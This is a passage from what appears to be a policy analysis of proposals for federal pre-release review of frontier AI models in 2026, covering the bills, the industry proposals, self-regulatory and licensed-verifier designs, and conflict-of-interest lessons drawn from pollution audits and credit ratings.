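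The bill also makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Restrictions imposed for that reason in any other way would be unenforceable. The clause is aimed at improvised restrictions, but whether it applies depends on the reason officials give. A future Secretary could cite military-intelligence uses abroad, as Lutnick did, and argue that the clause did not apply.

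### Three proposals from the summer of 2026

The three main texts from that summer would all require developers to undergo outside scrutiny, but they differ on what happens if it reveals problems.

The FRONTIER Act has no approval stage. A developer publishes its report before or at release, and very large developers must also keep a licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a developer that expects enormous benefits can justify a good deal of risk. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The developer must answer the verifier's recommendations and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report, but short of an emergency order, the bill contains no general power to hold a model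 until the developer carries out the recommendations.

OpenAI's proposal, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" (published on 2 June; reproduced and annotated by Khan), would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments", and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to disclose the findings and its response.

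Khan concludes that the proposal amounts to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure requirement, and thinks that is workable for most risks. Publicity embarrasses a developer that ignores a warning, and liability makes it pay for the harm. But neither can undo a catastrophe, which is the kind of harm the proposal mainly addresses. Its text also doesn't define "severe risk", although the duty to evaluate, the whistleblower protections and the liability rules all depend on that term.

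Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposite position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei wanted this power limited to those dangers and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline without any such protection.

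Anthropic's accompanying framework is weaker than the aviation comparison suggests. A regulator must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but the framework has no equivalent certificate for each model. It gives legislators several ways to "block or deter" unsafe releases and suggests that they could start with a lighter one. In the version it describes most fully, an agency looks for specified violations, such as a missing evaluation, an evaluator without enough access, or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency can then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

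Anthropic also lists restraints that Congress could add. One would require the agency to win a lawsuit before any remedy took effect, with provisional measures for emergencies. Another would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Both would make political abuse harder, but the second would also stop officials from acting on a danger that the evaluator had missed. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know of such dangers.

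OpenAI calls its proposed review "mandatory", but it would be advisory. Under the July bill, review would be advisory except in an emergency, when it would be binding. In his essay, Amodei proposes a fully binding review, but his company's framework would let Congress adopt a much less binding one.

### China's filing system

China already has a binding review, though it targets different dangers. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, treats a completed filing as a condition of launching, and its provincial offices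 examine applications first.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets the tests. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer, which is a sensible way to stop developers from making their models refuse everything. Content contrary to "core socialist values" comes first on the list of risks, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A pass therefore provides very little evidence about whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network.

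By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them during that year. Local offices had recorded another 105 applications that used models already on the register. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the assessment. The separate algorithm filing has a limit of 30 working days once the papers are complete, but companies have generally had to allow several months for the whole process. The Measures exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, such as internal models and purely foreign services.

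The Chinese record shows that a government can make hundreds of launches a year wait for its permission without shutting down the industry. DeepSeek and its competitors developed under this system. The record is poor evidence about a review for dangerous capabilities, which needs days or weeks of expert work on each model, though for far fewer models, since Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. Critics of any release veto fear that a government could use it to control speech, as China's system illustrates.

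### The case against a power to hold up releases

Delay does harm even when reviewers are right to be careful. Users wait for a better product, and network defenders wait for a better tool, which was OpenAI's complaint in June. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Amodei. In the same essay that recommends certification, he complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, partly because the system is built on the assumption that most candidates will fail. An AI regulator could come to make the same assumption. The strength of the objection depends largely on how often the power applies. A licence for every frontier model delays them all, including the harmless ones. A power to stop a model in an emergency causes almost no delay in a year without emergencies, so the objection is strong against the MONITOR Act and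 weak against section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

Critics also expect review to protect large, established companies, which can afford lawyers and testers and know the officials. Khan describes the requirements in OpenAI's proposal as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. High thresholds address most of this concern, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay for an evaluation, and the duties in the July bill grow with the developer's size. But a newcomer that has just crossed the threshold, and whose investors are waiting for its first product, could lose a funding round because of a three-week hold that an established company would barely notice. Whether this harm to newcomers outweighs the benefit of review depends on how long reviews take.

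The most serious objection to a statutory veto is political misuse. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee, and under the July bill must consult the department's AI security official but need not follow the advice. A president's allies could get quick approval while a company that had quarrelled with the Pentagon waited. Yet officials held back two companies' models in June without a statutory veto. Rejecting a formal power would leave the government with informal ones that have no criteria, hearings or time limits. A narrow statute that replaced them would probably reduce the room for abuse, provided that courts could review an order quickly, and the 45 days in the July bill are too long for that.

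An American veto cannot stop foreign developers from releasing their models, which is a good argument against long holds but not against short ones while American developers lead. Congress could regulate foreign companies that sell access in the United States, but if a Chinese developer published a model's weights, Congress could not remove copies from computers around the world. Once the weights of an equally capable foreign model are public, holding back an American one protects nobody and loses American companies customers. Until then, a hold gives defenders time to repair their systems. If foreign models are four months behind, a six-week hold gives defenders six weeks. A one-year hold gives them only four months, and the remaining eight would mostly harm American companies.

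Amodei also concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He argues that the risks were too vague for binding rules in 2023 and 2024 but are now clear. This is more convincing for hacking, where testers can watch a model exploit a real flaw, than for loss of control or automated research, where Khan finds no accepted way to measure progress. If the reviewer blocked a release because of either of those risks, it would be relying on judgement, and the developer would have no agreed test to dispute the decision. Congress could reasonably start with a binding power over cyber and biological risks, and require only reporting on loss of control and automated research until better tests exist.

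### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced the bill, with three sponsors from each party, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still showed no later action in September. Saxena (2026) reported that month, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

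By 4 December Representative Trahan had a revised version, which Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not formally joined. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft and the only one of the three December bills with support from both parties. Senator Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a package. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

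Whether federal law should override state law has been one of the main bargaining points. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft preceding the July bill would have restricted state regulation for three years. The July text barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. The industry wanted a federal law to do so, and leaving this out may make a binding review harder to pass. The states' experience also suggests that a binding review would be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state measures resembling existing industry practice became law, while the strictest ones failed.

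The administration prefers agreements to regulation. At the signing of the September accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The six signatories have since set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next, which Democrats will control. The bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

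## Choosing who runs the review

A review involves four jobs: writing the standard, testing the model against it, deciding what happens next, and being able to overrule that decision. One office could do most of this, or Congress could divide the work. The American proposals of 2026 take four forms: a government agency, a self-regulatory organisation, private verifiers with a government licence, and federally funded research centres that advise an agency. A self-regulatory organisation is paid for by an industry, and makes and enforces that industry's rules under an agency's supervision.

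The table describes verifiers as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would license them, and research centres as the Federation of American Scientists would use them.

| Form | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The agency, within any statute | Its own staff | Its head or a cabinet secretary | The president; courts, where the law allows |
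| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, with the agency's approval | The organisation's staff | The organisation, at first | The supervising agency, then a federal court |
| Licensed verifiers | Congress sets a general test; each verifier proposes methods for CAISI to approve | The verifier that the developer hires | The developer, which can face penalties afterwards | CAISI can order a new audit or revoke the verifier's licence |
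| Research centres | Federal agencies | The research centre | Federal agencies | The president; courts, where the law allows |

### Agencies and the president's power to dismiss

An agency's staff can hold security clearances and read intelligence about attackers, and the companies they test do not pay their salaries. An agency also has the clearest legal authority, because nobody disputes that a government department may enforce the law.

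CAISI's main weakness is its exposure to the government of the day. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who got the job instead, resigned without a public explanation in July after about three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. It is reasonable to be cautious about a reviewer who has worked for a developer. But Anthropic was also in a public quarrel with the administration, so it was hard to tell whether officials were protecting the centre's independence or reducing it.

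Congress used to be able to address this by putting an agency under a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a stated cause. The Supreme Court accepted that arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but overruled that decision on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed her removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress may not give this protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains.

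In the ruling, Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In a separate, narrow ruling, the Court found that the administration had failed to let a member of the Federal Reserve's board argue her case when Trump fired her for cause (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). An AI regulator that could block a release would almost certainly exercise executive power, but a body that only tested models and published the results might not. Congress may therefore still be able to protect that body's director from being fired at will, though this is a guess about how the courts would apply a new ruling.

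*Slaughter* makes little difference to the bills that were before Congress in December, because the president could always dismiss the Commerce Secretary, whose department would house the new regulator. It does prevent Congress from creating a more independent regulator, so procedure is the main protection Congress can offer. A president can fire an official who refuses to block a model, but under a law like the July FRONTIER Act, the replacement would still have to write findings and defend them at a hearing.

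### When the same office writes the test and marks it

An agency may also end up checking its own work, even if it is independent of the president. Executive Order 14409 assigns officials from three departments, including the director of the NSA, to write a secret benchmark for covered models. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch an error from outside. This slightly overstates the director's role, but the objection mostly holds because the director helps write the benchmark and outsiders can't see it.

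If the benchmark's hacking tasks closely resemble published exercises that a model saw in training, the model's score will be too high. The office that chose the tasks may not think to check for this or may not want to admit it. Outside researchers regularly find such faults in public benchmarks, but they can't examine a classified one.

The federation proposes that the Department of War appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These non-profit organisations, some of them attached to universities, work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. The federation names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an independent assessor examines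 the service and officials then decide whether to authorise it.

The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they depend on the government's money rather than developers'. The NSA sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be checking the work of the agency that pays for it. Officials could also ignore a centre's advice without anyone knowing, since much of it would be classified. It would help to make the deciding agency explain in writing, at least to the congressional intelligence committees, why it had rejected a centre's findings.

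An extra assessor also takes time. The federation accepts this cost and considers it manageable, because the centres already work for the department.

### How FINRA works

The most popular proposal of the summer was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and the industry funds it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises it.

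FINRA drafts its own rules, which normally need the SEC's approval. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. FINRA's staff examine firms and bring disciplinary cases. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

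The SEC's control grew over time. When Congress set up the system in the 1930s, the stock exchanges were to lead, and the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change the rules. Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that federal control over an AI version would grow too, because a private body that can keep a company out of a market will always attract demands for such control.

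FINRA's record with the firms it polices is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply, Kahn reports. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of FINRA, but SLCG worked from public records that others can check.

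FINRA differs from an AI review body in other ways. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. An AI body would have perhaps five important members, and losing the cooperation of one could leave it unable to do its job. FINRA also mainly polices how firms behave, whereas an AI reviewer would have to test each new product before its release. The AI reviewer would also handle far more dangerous information. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would produce such findings routinely, and foreign spies would target it.

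### The proposals of Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Thomas proposed a supervised self-regulator for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper, calling it "FARO", and proposed applying the rules to foreign models too. In the long run, Google envisages each country testing its own companies' models and recognising other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. The leading AI companies would fund a standards body under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, and Kahn presumes that the companies would also have seats. The body would write and run the tests, including the benchmark that determines which models count as frontier. Government agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that involved national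 security.

Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, but submission could become compulsory for any model on the American market once the tests had proved effective. Kahn writes that companies would submit a model at least 30 days before release, which would guarantee the testers a month, but Nguyen and colleagues write that they would do so up to 30 days before, which would let a developer give the testers only a week.

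A bigger gap is who decides whether the tests have proved effective. If the companies that pay for the body had a say, the voluntary stage could last for years. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety organisation, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but called for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Thomas adds that none of the proposals explains who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding.

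Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the version of the story in Claims Journal, the plan would have an independent regulator report to the SEC and would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks were interested because they wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what tests it would require, or what the SEC would do.

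The SEC has more experience supervising self-regulators than any other agency, but it lacks the technical staff and secure facilities to judge tests for hacking or biological weapons. Thomas would instead build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models, and separate it from NIST, which has no regulatory role.

Hassabis's idea was popular in the industry. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation. This support made the plan politically plausible, but it does not show that the body would be strict, since several of these people run companies that it would regulate.

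In August the administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) described the same delay on 28 August in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*. The White House then chose a looser arrangement, the September accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the accord had no enforcement mechanism and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Hassabis had wanted his standards body running before the end of the year, but by early December it did not exist, and there was no public sign that the administration had revived the order.

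### The constitutional challenge

Reviving the plan would also mean answering a legal objection. The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving a private body unsupervised power to coerce people. A private organisation may help run a regulatory programme only if it remains subordinate to public officials.

FINRA has run into this limit. When it tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded in 2024, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. The self-regulator that Congress authorized for horse racing has faced similar lawsuits. In 2022 another appeals court ruled against that system because the supervising agency could not rewrite the racing body's rules, and Congress quickly gave the agency that power.

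Thomas proposes that the supervisor approve every rule, write its own if the organisation fails to act, and have the power to enforce the rules directly. A developer could appeal from the organisation's board to the supervisor and then to a federal court. This largely deals with the objection to private rule-making, but it may not be enough for an order blocking a release, which could do most of its damage before an appeal was over. Alpine's case suggests that the supervisor would have to review a block before it took effect.

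That would be slower, and speed is one of the main reasons for using a private body. Frazier argues that the whole design has this problem, because the approvals and appeals that satisfy the Constitution cause the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues, more radically, that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a copy for AI would be too. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how federal officers are appointed, usually through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate, and Morgan argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without such an appointment. The Washington Legal Foundation, where Morgan is a lawyer, made the same argument about FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Appeals courts have upheld self-regulation by brokers since the 1950s, mostly against the delegation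 argument, and a ruling that accepted Morgan's argument would upset a system on which the whole securities industry depends. But the Supreme Court had just overturned a 1935 precedent, so a new regulator could not safely assume that it would win.

Together with *Slaughter*, this argument weakens the strongest case for a private body. Thomas hopes a private board would be independent of politics because the president could not remove its members. But if a court found that the board exercised executive power, *Slaughter* would presumably let the president remove them. If the court found that the board did not exercise executive power, because the supervisor had the last word, the president could still control the outcome by dismissing the supervisor.

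So a private board probably can't stop a president from making the final decision, but it could protect the testing. If the board chose its own staff and published their findings, a president could still release a model that had failed or block one that had passed, but the public would know that the decision contradicted the test results.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

Licensed verifiers raise fewer constitutional problems, because they report on developers without giving them orders. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan set out such a system in detail in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June before introducing the FRONTIER Act.

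A would-be verifier would send CAISI's director a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would check that a developer had corrected a problem, and how it would keep up with new technology. The director could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law's enactment, and the verifier would audit them every six months.

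The developer would have to show the verifier unredacted records and give it access to staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the verifier's lead auditor would have to state whether the response was adequate.

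This separates the jobs more cleanly than the executive order does. Congress would define an acceptable level of risk, verifiers would propose ways to measure it, and CAISI would judge their proposals. CAISI could also order a second audit to reproduce a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved fell short. Several verifiers with different methods would be more likely to expose one another's mistakes than a single office would be to expose its own.

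The weakness for a pre-deployment review is that the audits follow the calendar rather than the release schedule. A developer could launch a new model the week after an audit and not face another for almost six months. CAISI could order an extra audit after a major change, but the draft does not require the developer to wait for the result.

Developers would also choose their own verifier and would have a reason to prefer a lenient one, though the licence sets a minimum standard. Verifiers would not be fully independent of the government either. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director who grants and revokes their licences, so a verifier that embarrassed the administration could fear losing its licence. Under the draft, expert panels would advise on licences, which would make a vindictive decision easier to spot.

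DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and that the draft's audit provisions would have expired after three years. The July FRONTIER Act kept the idea of licensed verifiers. Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits, while Virginia told officials to study whether licensed verifiers would work.

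The six signatories of the September accord have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but those auditors resemble these verifiers in name only. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they have no licence to lose if they do it badly.

### Dividing the work between several bodies

Some critics of a single AI regulator want to combine these forms. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom previously held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST, would keep writing standards, building testing equipment and running tests separate. Companies could pay for shared equipment, but not for deciding what "safe" means. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the tests. For example, they suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. They doubt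 that a majority of public members on a board is enough, because those members' interests can shift over time.

Frazier would divide the work by type of risk. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the cybersecurity agency, CISA, and another for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set the minimum tests. A federal agency would make any decision to punish a developer or suspend a release, or promptly review it before it took effect. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us…*, similarly concludes from the history of finance that private regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

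Separating standard-writing from testing seems worthwhile because it gives someone a reason to look for mistakes. Dividing the work by type of danger is harder to justify at present. The same model may be good at both hacking and biology, so its developer would have to deal with several bodies before a release, and those bodies would compete for the few people who can do the tests. Frazier also concedes that developers might try to get their models assigned to the most lenient body. With so few frontier developers in the country, one technical organisation with separate teams would probably be faster.

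Most of these designs need a statute, especially to make membership or audits compulsory. Thomas suggests that a president could start without one by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, then making compliance with its standards a condition of federal contracts. The research centres could probably start soonest because they already have contracts with the Department of War, but developers would still have to agree to give them the models.

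## Paying for the review and preventing conflicts of interest

A testing organisation can be formally separate from developers and still need their goodwill to survive. Suppose a non-profit earns a third of its income from testing one company's models. Its director knows that a damning report could shrink next year's budget, even if the company never makes a threat. Reviewers can also come to depend on developers in ways less obvious than fees.

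| Source of dependence | Rule that answers it | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A public body sets the fee in advance and pays it from a common pool | Someone has to collect the money and estimate a fair price |
| Repeat business | A public body assigns the reviewer for a fixed term | A developer cannot replace a slow or incompetent reviewer itself |
| Free computing credits | The reviewer buys its own computing, or gets an amount fixed before testing starts | Large bills for the reviewer |
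| Future jobs | Staff wait a year or more before joining a developer they have reviewed | Fewer applicants, or pay during the wait |
| Shareholdings | Staff sell their shares in all AI developers before they start | Recruits from the industry may give up a lot of money |
| Control over publication | The developer can ask only for the removal of genuine secrets, by a deadline, and an outsider settles disputes | Legal work, and some risk that a secret gets out |

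Computing credits can bias a result toward making a model look safer than it is, because a tester who runs out of them makes fewer attempts at a dangerous task. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from the companies it works with. This doesn't show that METR's findings, which it publishes, are biased. But a developer could weaken METR's tests by supplying fewer credits, without disputing its reports.

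A tester who owns stock in one developer gains if the review delays a competitor's model, so keeping former employees off their old employer's models isn't enough to prevent conflicts of interest. Federal employees already face criminal penalties for working on matters that affect their own finances, and if they have to sell shares to comply, they can usually defer the tax on the gain. Congress would have to extend both the prohibition and the tax relief to cover a private verifier's staff. The rule on testers' later jobs also has a precedent, since senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have recently examined.

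Publication is the hardest of these to settle by contract, because developers currently decide who can test their models. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. A tester who publishes unwelcome findings about one model may be denied access to the next.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on which rules work comes from pollution audits of factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits of plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row,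 and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten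 days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers measured lying under the old system by sending the same colleges to some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Most of the invented readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

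The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly at plants that had not hired it, so better auditors choosing the better-paid work doesn't explain the result.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network. J-PAL credits the reform with cutting both air and water pollution, but the fall in air pollution reported in the paper is small and could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's own files suggest that honest reports changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely to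 follow. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

The experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had an effect of its own. The experiment was also too short, at two years, to show whether auditors and recheckers would eventually collude. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 a plant, against benefits of $7,300.

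The regulator approved similar rules for its audit scheme in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Under the statewide version, software picks the auditor, and neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have any say in the choice. The plant still pays for the audit, but at a fixed price, and it can no longer use the money to influence the auditor.

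### Which parts would work for AI

Most American proposals for outside auditors resemble Gujarat's old system. Under the Great American AI Act, developers would choose and pay a licensed verifier, and the companies that signed the September accord are hiring their own auditors. Revocable licences are worth having, but Gujarat's auditors lied even though they could lose theirs.

As in Gujarat, it would be easy to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. CAISI could assign a verifier to each developer and pay it from a common pool. Assignments by lottery would be more predictable than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms took part, because there are only about five developers and perhaps three or four organisations able to test their models. They would all soon know each other. But a random draw would still stop officials from sending the harshest tester to a company the president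 disliked. Assignments should probably last two or three years, since a new team needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year for financial auditors for the same reason.

Rechecks are harder for models than for chimneys. Two teams measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two teams testing the same model may disagree because one worked harder to elicit its capabilities. A recheck would therefore need two parts. Rerunning a sample of the first team's tests would show whether it had reported them honestly, and having other people test the model afresh would show whether it had missed something. The reruns take fairly little work, but fresh testing uses up scarce testers, so it makes sense to save it for the models that matter most.

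The review should leave out the bonus, even though it seems to have worked, because no meter can measure a model's true ability to break into a network. A bonus for alarming discoveries would lead testers to exaggerate, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team would lead them to avoid saying anything unusual.

Having few testers could help in one way, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument in principle but say recent American history shows that concern for reputation isn't enough. The credit-rating industry is a good example.

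### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings, but since the 1970s the main agencies have charged the issuer, the company or bank selling the debt. Three agencies dominated the market. Many regulations and investment rules relied on their ratings, so a bank selling bonds backed by home loans badly needed the top grade, triple-A.

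The bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the most generous. An agency that insisted on tougher terms could lose the fee for that deal and for the bank's later deals. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, called the agencies key enablers of the meltdown. It found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and the agencies' drive for market share, but also faulty computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight. Because the models were faulty, even honest analysts using them would have made serious mistakes.

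Two 2011 studies cited by Duflo and colleagues help to separate bias from error. Griffin and Tang found that staff who monitored existing ratings at one agency judged complex mortgage products more accurately than the business-side colleagues who had issued the ratings. Both teams worked for the same agency, so a lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

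Reform began in 2008, when New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to require payment up front, which made it harder for issuers to pay only for the ratings they liked. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept sales staff out of rating decisions and gave the SEC a dedicated office to examine the agencies every year. If an analyst left to work for an issuer, the agency also had to review the analyst's recent ratings of that issuer for signs of bias.

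The Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain deals, much as Gujarat assigned auditors, but the final law required a study instead. The SEC never set up the board, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

An AI developer could shop around in the same way by asking three verifiers for private trial runs and hiring the most lenient for the official report. If developers are still allowed to choose their verifiers, they should at least have to register every verifier they approach and pay each one regardless of its findings.

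### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

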